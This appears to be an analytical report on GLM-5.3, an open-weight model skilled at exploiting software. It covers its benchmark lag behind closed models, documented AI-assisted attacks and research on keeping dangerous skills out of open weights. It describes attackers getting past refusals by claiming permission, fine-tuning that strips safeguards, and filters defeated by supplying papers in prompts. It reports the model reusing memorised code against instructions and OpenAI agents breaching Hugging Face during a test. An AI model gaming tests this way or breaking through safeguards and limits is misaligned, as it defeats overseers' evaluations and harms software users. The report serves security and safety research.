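Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but delayed releasing the weights for two weeks, citing the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws. KrASIA reports that the company planned to offer the most sensitive functions only to selected partners and verified users at first.

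The delay gave the partners a short head start. According to Axios, Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over the model once the weights were public.

Z.ai's announcement was titled "GLM-5.3: Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", according to noze's benchmark analysis, *GLM-5.3*. "Emergent" suggests that nobody set out to teach the model to hack, but Axios reported that Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments.

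These accounts are mostly about different skills. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai deliberately added training that rewarded the model for finding flaws, and the model got better at finding them. Its score for exploiting flaws also more than doubled, which Z.ai had not intended. So "emergent" fairly describes some of the exploit-building but is misleading for the flaw-finding. The gain in exploitation was only partly surprising, because the two skills overlap. A model can prove that a flaw is real by making the program fail, which is also the first stage of the exploits in ExploitBench. Training a model only to help defenders could therefore easily make it better at attacking too.

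Because all the gains came from post-training, Z.ai could release a much stronger hacking model only two months after GLM-5.2.

### How good the assessors found it

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June as the successor to Mythos Preview. Baptista and Chen describe Mythos 5 as a version of Claude Fable 5 without the hacking safeguards, which is why some accounts give the same scores under Fable's name.

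| Z.ai's tests | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, finding and confirming flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Exploit tasks completed in two hours, out of 869 | 105 | 181 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours, out of 869 | 130 | 247 |

With the extra four hours, Mythos 5 completed another 66 tasks and GLM-5.3 only 25. The gap therefore grew when the models had more time, as it did with GLM-5.2 on AISI's network.

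The near-tie on CyberGym calls for some caution because the benchmark uses known flaws, and finding new ones is harder to score. *GLM-5.3* cites a result from the CyberGym paper in which people checked 759 program crashes and confirmed nine new flaws. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. That figure is more relevant than the benchmark, but it is the company's own count.

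Z.ai also had a commercial interest in looking close to the frontier. By late June its Hong Kong shares had risen more than 2,000% since their January listing, according to KrASIA, as investors took notice of GLM-5.2. The shares fell 3.6% on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. But the company published exploit scores that showed its model well behind Mythos 5, which makes its other figures a little easier to trust.

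Its claim of a large improvement also has some outside support. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code.

In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). CAISI is part of the US government, which accuses Z.ai of distilling American models. It is hard to say which way that would bias an estimate, because a long lag would make American companies look better, while a short one would help the case for tighter controls on Chinese companies.

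Anthropic's assessment followed on 29 September. In the Chrome test described earlier, Fasano and colleagues found that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. With 410 attempts each, chance could easily produce that difference, so the test does not show that either model was better. It does suggest that GLM-5.3 could do something Kimi K3 could not, because if the tasks were comparable, a model that succeeded 12% of the time would have only about a one in 200 chance of failing on all 41 flaws, as Kimi K3 did.

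Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and a dangerous open-weight rival supports Anthropic's argument for safeguards and restricted access. Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate GLM-5.3's skill than the weakness of the model's safeguards, because a more skilled rival makes Anthropic's lead look smaller. But the Anthropic model that GLM-5.3 had matched dated from April. Since June, Anthropic had been supplying vetted organisations with Mythos 5, which clearly outperformed GLM-5.3 in Z.ai's own tests.

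In October, Irregular, the security company that also tested GPT-6 Cyber, gave GLM-5.3 a harder test (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). The model had to carry out 13 multi-stage attacks on simulated networks, all based on real incidents, choosing its own route and recovering when something failed. It completed three of the 13 at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though counting an attack as completed after one success is a generous standard.

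Irregular also found a problem that affects many tests of flaw-finding. When it hid flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often remembered the original code. This contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what it had already found. Cutting off the model's internet access doesn't prevent this, because the code is in its training data.

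Closed models do this too, so memory may inflate every model's scores more than it distorts comparisons between them. Z.ai has not said when GLM-5.3's training data ends, and outsiders cannot tell which flaws and fixes the model had already seen. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to. It reached the right answers, so a test that checked only the answers would have missed this.

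Irregular is a security company, so it gains business when people worry about AI hacking. But its result is fairly modest and fits the other evidence. GLM-5.3 is close to the best closed models at finding flaws and roughly level with those from April at building exploits for one well-known target, but it is much less reliable at long attacks. Some of its ability carries over to real software, since Epoch AI used it to build working Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each.

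### Four months or seven

Mythos Preview came out on 7 April, and GLM-5.3 followed a little over four months later. GLM-5.3's weights were released less than five months after Mythos Preview. Yet Barry estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months in hacking, and ranks GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model.

Much of the difference comes from the end date used to measure the lag. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores on Epoch AI's hacking index, which works like its general one. GLM-5.3 scores 160, which falls between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Mythos Preview (165). Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months counts back to mid-March to mid-April from its publication on 16 October, so it includes the two months that GLM-5.3 had already been out.

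Epoch AI's scores imply a shorter lag when it is measured between release dates. The first closed models to score at least 160 came out in April, so GLM-5.3 was four to five months behind at release. CAISI's estimate of about four months also points to April. Epoch AI warns that some scores come from only a few tests, and GLM-5.3's could easily be wrong by a few points. If its true score were 157, the closest closed model would be GPT-5.4 and the lag would be five to six months.

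The table puts all the estimates on this basis.

| Open-weight model | Assessor and test | Closed models at the same level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several, January–September 2025 | AISI, unpublished tests | – | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | AISI, simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
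| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI, simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | Better than GLM-5.2 | At most 5–8 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | CAISI | – | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Anthropic, Chrome exploits | Mythos Preview | 4–5 months |
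| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Epoch AI, hacking index | Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | 4–6 months |

Whether GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview depends on the measure. It matches Mythos Preview within the margin of error on Anthropic's exploit test, but is five points behind on Epoch AI's index. By late October, no open-weight model had scored higher than GLM-5.3 on the index, so Mythos Preview still led there after six and a half months.

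Browser maintainers should probably go by the exploit test, because it shows that a model anyone can download may be about as dangerous to them as Mythos Preview was. The network tests suggest that a company worried about an intruder moving through its whole network has had somewhat longer to prepare. It is unclear how much longer, because nobody has published a result for GLM-5.3 on AISI's simulated network.

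### The closed frontier since August

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, within about a week of Z.ai publishing GLM-5.3's weights. Mantell and Stewart score both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 171 on the hacking index, 11 points above GLM-5.3. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to sell, had led GPT-5.4, a model from a month earlier, by eight points. Open-weight models were therefore further behind the frontier in October than GPT-5.4 had been behind Mythos Preview.

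Irregular's tests also show a gap. AsiaOne reports that Astra completed nine of ten attack scenarios, while GLM-5.3 completed three of 13. The two sets of scenarios were not identical, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the choice of scenarios is unlikely to account for most of it.

If open-weight models took four to five months to match Astra, the first would do so in January or early February 2027. That is probably too early, since open-weight models had not reached Mythos Preview's score after more than six months. But a single round of post-training could change this quickly, as it did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

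## What has happened in real attacks and defences

By early December 2026, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for three months. Experiments show that the model can build attacks that would work on ordinary people's computers, but there is much less evidence that criminals or spies have used it that way. In the best-documented attacks of 2026, investigators mostly found Claude and DeepSeek models, and most of those attacks began before GLM-5.3 came out.

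### Attacking Firefox through the patch gap

Open-source programmers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw days before users get the update. Security researchers call this interval the patch gap. A careful reader can tell from the fix where the flaw was while users are still running the flawed version. In the past, few attackers had the skill to build an exploit before the update arrived.

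*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could build exploits from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped for its Firefox browser. For each version of Firefox, the model had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day the version came out. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using about $1,000 of compute each time. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. The result was a web page that could copy files from a visitor's computer without a click or download.

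Mozilla now updates Firefox every week. An attacker who started on release day and took the full 48 hours would still have about five days before the next update, and longer against people who install updates late.

The six successes were not independent, though. All the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the same approach should now be harder. The $1,000 also leaves out the cost of getting the experiment to work, which brought the total to more than $100,000. Epoch AI spent about as much again trying to attack Google's Chrome, without success, though Ament and colleagues think that better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed.

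Earlier in the year, Claude Mythos Preview had also built working exploits from eight of 18 Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Anthropic counted successes per fix, whereas GLM-5.3 could pick the most promising fix waiting for each release. The two sets of exploits also did different things, so the results don't show that GLM-5.3 is the better model. Mythos Preview also built eight complete exploits from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. Epoch AI has not tested whether open-weight models can do that.

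Besides an exploit, a real attacker would need to find targets, deliver the exploit to them and avoid detection, according to Anthropic. With Firefox, that means getting people to open the page containing the exploit and then making use of whatever it steals. These steps would probably delay an established gang less than an amateur, because writing the exploit was the part that needed scarce expertise, and criminals already have plenty of practice at getting people to open links.

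Safeguards never hindered Epoch AI, which called the task a security exercise but otherwise behaved like an attacker. No company hosting the model, including Z.ai itself, refused or intervened.

### Which models attackers have used

Most of what outsiders know about the models attackers use comes from attackers' carelessness. CrowdStrike, a US security company, examined four hacking groups that had left their AI systems open on the internet. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, the groups were active between May and August. One broke into at least 15 organisations while targeting health care in Argentina, and the campaigns also hit government targets in Brazil and Colombia. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models. Two of the groups showed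 little technical skill but still got into several targets.

The identification is fairly firm here because CrowdStrike could examine the attackers' own machines. Cisco's security research group, Talos, found something similar in prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were mostly using closed models, some apparently through stolen business accounts.

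One operator relied much more on DeepSeek. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research group, found that the operator had tried several Chinese models and some Western tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* describes a session in May 2026 in which DeepSeek ran an attack through Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The operator still did some of the hacking by hand.

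Even this case provides little evidence about the effect of publishing weights. The operator sent requests to Western tools through an intermediary to make them harder to trace but connected to DeepSeek directly, and nothing in Unit 42's evidence shows the weights running on the operator's own machine. An attacker using DeepSeek's hosted service could have done the same even if DeepSeek had never published the weights. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups more than doubled their attacks after they began handing routine tasks to AI. The same doubt about published weights applies there, and the timing doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

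The attack on Taiwan's government is the best-known case and one of the least certain. In August, the Israeli security company Dream said that a team of AI agents had spent four days breaking into the systems of an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. The agents compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*. They also scanned the nuclear safety agency for flaws. Dream said it had recovered the agents' entire workspace, but it would not share the data with Reuters, according to *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026).

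Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that attacks took place in July and said the hackers had combined manual work with AI agents. Neither the ministry nor Reuters named a model. TechRadar wrote that the attack used "eight open-source AI models", but Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* describes up to eight agents working in parallel, inside a framework built from two open-source projects, Hermes Agent and OpenClaw. Both are harnesses that can run closed models. The operator may well have chosen an open-weight model, as in the Unit 42 case, but the public evidence is not enough to tell. Either way, the attack came a month before GLM-5.3's weights were available.

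Investigators can tell even less about which model was used when they have only the attack itself to examine. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Google's finding that a criminal group had used AI to find an unknown flaw and build an exploit for it. Google was confident that AI had been used because the code contained an invented severity score and read like a textbook. Such clues can suggest that a language model wrote the code, but they are poor evidence of which one.

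In a case from November, an attacker used an AI agent but still depended on old weaknesses to break in. The security company CloudSEK found a server belonging to an affiliate of the ransomware gang Rhysida. IntelFusions' *Rhysida affiliate ran ransomware attacks with an AI agent* (2026) describes how the affiliate used OpenCode, an open-source agent harness, to scout targets, build tools and carry work over between sessions. A search of hundreds of thousands of British web addresses for one flaw produced no confirmed hits. The successful break-ins relied on leaked passwords and a single flaw that victims had not patched. The agent probably saved the affiliate a lot of labour, but a determined criminal could have done the same work without it.

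These cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. A skilled group that wanted to hide its work would have good reason to run open weights on a private server, where no AI company could see its requests, and would be less likely to leave that server open. Reports also come late. CrowdStrike published its findings in late October, two to five months after the attacks. With a similar delay, many attacks that used GLM-5.3 in September would only now be coming to light.

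### The surge of October 2026

October brought so many serious flaws that people began to call it Black October. The most serious were two in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. Together known as PHP2Shell, they let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

Defenders used closed models to find both flaws. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in an audit that OpenAI had paid for. Google's Wiz team independently found both some weeks later, with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do, but Calif said that its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model.

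Then the news leaked before the fix was ready (Simon and Roose, 2026, *AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak*). The first attempts to exploit the flaws came on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). The patches followed four days later, and mass attacks began soon after. By then, European and British authorities had advised organisations to take systems offline.

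Some of the attacks did real damage. Between The Hacks' *Black October and Cybersecurity's Urgency Problem* cites research by Dream on a campaign that took over 24 firewalls and an internal server. Three of the machines were in a US government-affiliated environment. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, links the hackers to China.

A closed model helped to find at least one of the flaws, a leak gave attackers a head start, and anyone else could then use the patches to locate the flaws. This was another example of the patch gap, on a much larger scale than in the Firefox case. The attackers may have used open-weight models to build their exploits, but none of these accounts identifies one.

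The US cybersecurity agency CISA confirmed on 27 October that attackers were using another of the month's flaws, in Brotli, a widely used compression component. The software company Broadcom knew of no attacks on the VMware flaws it announced that month. Between The Hacks warns against treating every PHP website as a potential victim, because many run patched versions or have settings that block the attack.

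A count of disclosures is a bad measure of harm because every disclosed flaw is one that somebody has found and can now fix, so a rising count may partly reflect better defence. A rising count becomes dangerous when fixes arrive faster than people can install them. The number of flaws that attackers use is more informative, and it seems to be rising too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Woollacott's article on the same study, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), puts the growth in exploitation at almost 100%. GLM-5.3's weights can't explain much of that growth, because they had been public for only about a month when Google published its study on 30 September.

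### Open weights on the defending side

The clearest defensive use of an open-weight model came after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face first tried to analyse its logs with closed models, but the developers' filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's account, quoted by The Stack, this also had the advantage of keeping the attackers' data in house.

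Cisco Talos argues that refusals like these give attackers an advantage, because defenders lose time while attackers use unrestricted models. But most of the hackers whose logs it studied were using closed models. CrowdStrike's cases suggest that attackers instead gain an advantage by getting past the safeguards. All four groups did so, often by saying that they had permission to test the target. Hugging Face couldn't get an answer even though it really was investigating an attack on its own systems.

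Open-weight models also help defenders find flaws before an attack. Axios reports that Z.ai credits its GLM models with finding flaws, including some in the Linux kernel and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This could help volunteers who have no security budget, if they have time to fix what the model finds.

### Would an open-weight Mythos have been a disaster?

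Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has argued since April that people exaggerate the danger of open weights. But even then, in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he accepted that hacking was a more concrete worry than earlier ones about GPT-4 and biology. According to a summary by 4o4-ai, one of the post's main arguments is that downloaded weights are not enough without the computing power and tools to use them.

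GLM-5.3 seemed to offer a test of predictions that current open-weight models would cause unprecedented harm. In early October, Lambert wrote that it had reached Mythos Preview's level, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. Lambert concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, there would have been more attacks, but the world would have been "more or less fine", and expected the predictions of unprecedented harm to prove wrong.

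PHP2Shell followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now thought "fine" might undersell the coming change in how the industry maintains software, which would be expensive and difficult. The post also quotes warnings from April, when the podcaster Rob Wiblin said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster" and Zvi Mowshowitz predicted chaos. Lambert considers Mowshowitz's warning the more reasonable, and says the chaos has so far been limited to companies that run large digital products.

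Lambert's case is weakest where it uses GLM-5.3's release in August to judge what a leak of Mythos Preview in April would have done. Before GLM-5.3's weights came out, selected defenders had spent more than four months finding flaws with Mythos Preview. An April leak would have given attackers the same ability from the first day, while those flaws were still in place. A quiet September is consistent with Lambert's view that the danger was never so great, but also with the view that the head start worked.

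Fasano and colleagues judge that GLM-5.3, with its weak safeguards, significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though they agree that it also helps defenders. The Firefox experiment supports their judgement about capability. Lambert, discussing the same experiment, correctly notes that an exploit is only one stage of an attack. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

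Others think the argument about a leak no longer matters much. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, took this to mean that nobody could restrict these abilities to well-meaning users any longer. The programmer who writes as antirez considers open weights the mildest of AI's risks and expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading developer. The Hugging Face break-in began in one of OpenAI's tests, so it is at least a small example of such an accident.

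Neither Wiblin nor Lambert said in advance how much harm would show who was right. Wiblin gave no date or size for his "disaster", and Lambert concedes that "fine" needed a clearer definition. Two dozen hijacked firewalls are well short of a disaster, even if someone eventually traces them to an open-weight model, but they are more harm than Lambert could have cited in early October.

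## Tests of whether dangerous skills can be kept out of open weights

GLM-5.3's safeguards never hindered Epoch AI's attacks on Firefox, but stricter refusals would not have made the model much safer once its weights were public, because users can train refusals out and the skills remain. Developers have more to gain from leaving a dangerous skill out of the model, if they can make it expensive to put back.

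### How easily refusals come off

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. It scored each model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general-knowledge test. After the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74. A few trials with models of 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

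The condition about general knowledge matters because an attack can make a model compliant but leave it unable to help much. When the researchers dropped this condition, one attack on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B cut the model's general score from 59% to 18%.

Five of the 21 models had defences designed to survive tampering. One was TAR, which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They reported that its safeguards held after hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. In the later tests, TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model scored only about 18% on general knowledge, compared with about 45% without TAR. Most of the difference came from wrong answers rather than badly formatted ones.

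Inventors and outside testers disagree partly because their attacks differ in strength. Hossain and colleagues could tune a defence called Booster to reduce one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 under a deliberately weak attack, but no version they tried kept the score below 0.82 under a full-strength attack.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. The company assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

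The refusals were no obstacle. Further training brought the refusal rate close to zero while the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, the researchers also trained the model on biology problems and on searching the web. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than OpenAI's closed model o3 on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, and lower than o3 on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the two models were about equal on average. The fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline on written questions about biological threats but trailed experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Most of its improvement came from answering questions it had previously refused and from using the web.

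The hacking version hardly improved. Its gain on professional-level contest problems was within the margin of error, and neither it nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Removing refusals didn't help because gpt-oss had never refused these tasks. It failed because of mistakes such as misjudging time limits, mishandling its tools and giving up on promising approaches.

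OpenAI's internal scale has a level called High, one below Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either field. It also found that on most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. OpenAI then released the weights.

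OpenAI was evaluating its own model, but the study was more demanding than the usual check of how often a model refuses. The researchers used the company's best training methods, which few attackers could match. But they acknowledge they may have missed stronger ways to bring out the model's abilities, because their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software.

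The biology result is probably a fair estimate for that model at that time, but the hacking result is a poor guide to later models. A year later, Z.ai more than doubled GLM-5.2's exploit score with post-training alone, so a model that starts with better general skills may gain much more from extra training than gpt-oss did.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

OpenAI's finding on whether the model reaches High concerns absolute risk, or how much harm people could do with it. Its comparison with other open-weight models concerns marginal risk, or how much harm the release adds to what people could already do. If an equally capable model is already available for download, releasing another adds little risk, even if both are very dangerous.

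Marginal risk is worth measuring because withholding a model protects almost nobody if an equivalent one is available, but it is hard to measure well. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to fine-tune the competing models for harm, so they compared a harmfully fine-tuned gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models that had not been tuned this way. The comparison therefore probably overstates the marginal risk of gpt-oss.

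More seriously, each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of models can reach a dangerous level even if no single one adds much, so they want developers to also consider absolute risk.

Epoch AI's general capabilities index shows how this can happen. In the September 2026 scores given earlier, the open-weight record rose by almost 18 points between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K3 in July 2026. It took six steps, and four of them were smaller than three points. Someone who looked only at the latest step would usually have seen a minor improvement. (The index measures general ability, so this illustrates the arithmetic and not the growth of any particular danger.)

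A cautious developer can't stop other companies from raising the baseline against which a release's added risk is measured. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company may consider a model too dangerous to publish while another publishes a similar one with very little evaluation. The first company can then truthfully say that releasing its own model would add almost no risk.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a language model

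If fine-tuning can bring out whatever a model has learned, the alternative is to keep it from learning certain things at all. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats.

The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8–9% of all documents. A less strict version, used in the last part of training, used a small language model to choose which of these documents to remove. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

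The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public set of questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They scored about the same as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

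The filtered models also resisted later training for more than ten times as long as models that had learned the dangerous material and then been trained to suppress it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, across 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, although it quickly undid the suppression in the others.

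That is a big improvement on earlier defences, but the filtering is still cheap to attack. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one of these fine-tuning runs at about $50 and consider it enough to reverse the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much, since anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data might be harder to get than computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. Filtering may therefore be most useful where the missing information is hard to find.

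Filtering training data helps much less if someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. Researchers had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone who could read the right summary. The filtered models had no knowledge of the subject, but they did well when the summary was in the prompt because they could still read it. A model connected to a search engine could presumably get around the filter in the same way, though its user could also read the search results directly.

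Another defence, circuit breaking, prevented this by scrambling the model's internal processing of such topics. It worked well with filtering, but no defence in the study, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant paper.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false information about biological threats, hoping it would be harder to correct than a gap in knowledge. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

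### Newer methods and larger models

These models were small and weak by current standards, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. The evidence so far is encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data for models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical words and passages rather than whole documents, so a history article that mentions a disease would lose only the medical parts.

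At the largest size, the filtered model was as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. A model filtered by discarding whole documents was only as bad as one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation. Both gaps grew with model size. The largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions but showed no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. They were also ten times as resistant to fine-tuning as a model treated with a leading unlearning method, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining.

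Rathi and Radford found that refusal training worked better on the filtered models in their tests. Some critics of filtering had worried about the opposite result, on the grounds that a model needs to know about a dangerous subject to recognise requests it should refuse.

Filtering also limits honest users, since a model that hasn't learned virology can't help a vaccine researcher. Training a second, unfiltered model for approved users would be very expensive. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a way to get both models from a single training run. Their method, GRAM, adds small modules to the model and steers what the model learns about each sensitive subject into the module for that subject. A developer can then delete the virology module from the version it publishes and keep the complete model for customers it has vetted.

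In models with up to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering the training data. For five combinations of subjects, GRAM needed a fifth of the computation required to train a separate filtered model for each. However, the simulated attackers had only about half a million tokens for fine-tuning, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the missing ability.

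### Biological models trained without viruses

Developers of biological tools already filter the training data of downloadable models. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. ESM3's developers removed a large set of viral proteins from the training data for ESM3-open, the downloadable version of that protein model. An agent that runs one of these tools can't add what the tool never learned unless it retrains the tool.

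Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how much retraining the version of Evo 2 with 7 billion weights would need to model viruses it had not been trained on. After less than an hour of fine-tuning on some species of virus, using one data-centre chip, it could model a closely related species that was not in its training data. More distant relatives were much harder to model. In one family of viruses, 2,000 steps of training made no significant difference to how well it modelled a group that the researchers had held back.

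They also tested how well the model predicted the effects of mutations in human viruses, using a rank correlation that is 1 if the model puts the mutations in exactly the order found in the laboratory and 0 if there is no relationship. Fine-tuning raised the correlation from 0.034 to 0.164 in about 29 chip-hours, or roughly $115 at $4 an hour. The new score was close to that of a comparable model trained with viral data.

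Wei and colleagues got almost the same result, 0.159, without changing the model. They used a small set of laboratory measurements to fit a simple formula that turned Evo 2's internal values into predictions. They take this as evidence that the filtered model already contained relevant knowledge. But the same procedure with Llama 3.1, a language model that had not been trained on DNA sequences, reached about 0.10, so much of the result probably came from the measurements themselves.

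The experiment shows that the filter is easy to undo, but the model was not very good at the task. A correlation of 0.16 is weak, and the researchers say that people could not readily exploit the model's current abilities for harm.

Nobody outside the developers' labs could say how much the filter had weakened Evo 2, because there was no unfiltered version to compare it with. Maiwald and colleagues, some of them from AISI, avoided this problem by training pairs of protein models, one with viral data and one without. They used ESM-2, an older design from the same family as ESM3, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights.

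Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, as intended, and the effect was greater in larger models. At 3 billion weights, it lowered the rank correlation for mutations in viral proteins by 0.124 and barely changed it for other proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered models improved on viral proteins only about a third as much as the unfiltered ones. In the models with 650 million weights, removing only the proteins of viruses that infect humans, 0.11% of the data, reduced the ability to predict viral sequences almost two-thirds as much as removing all viral proteins and their close relatives.

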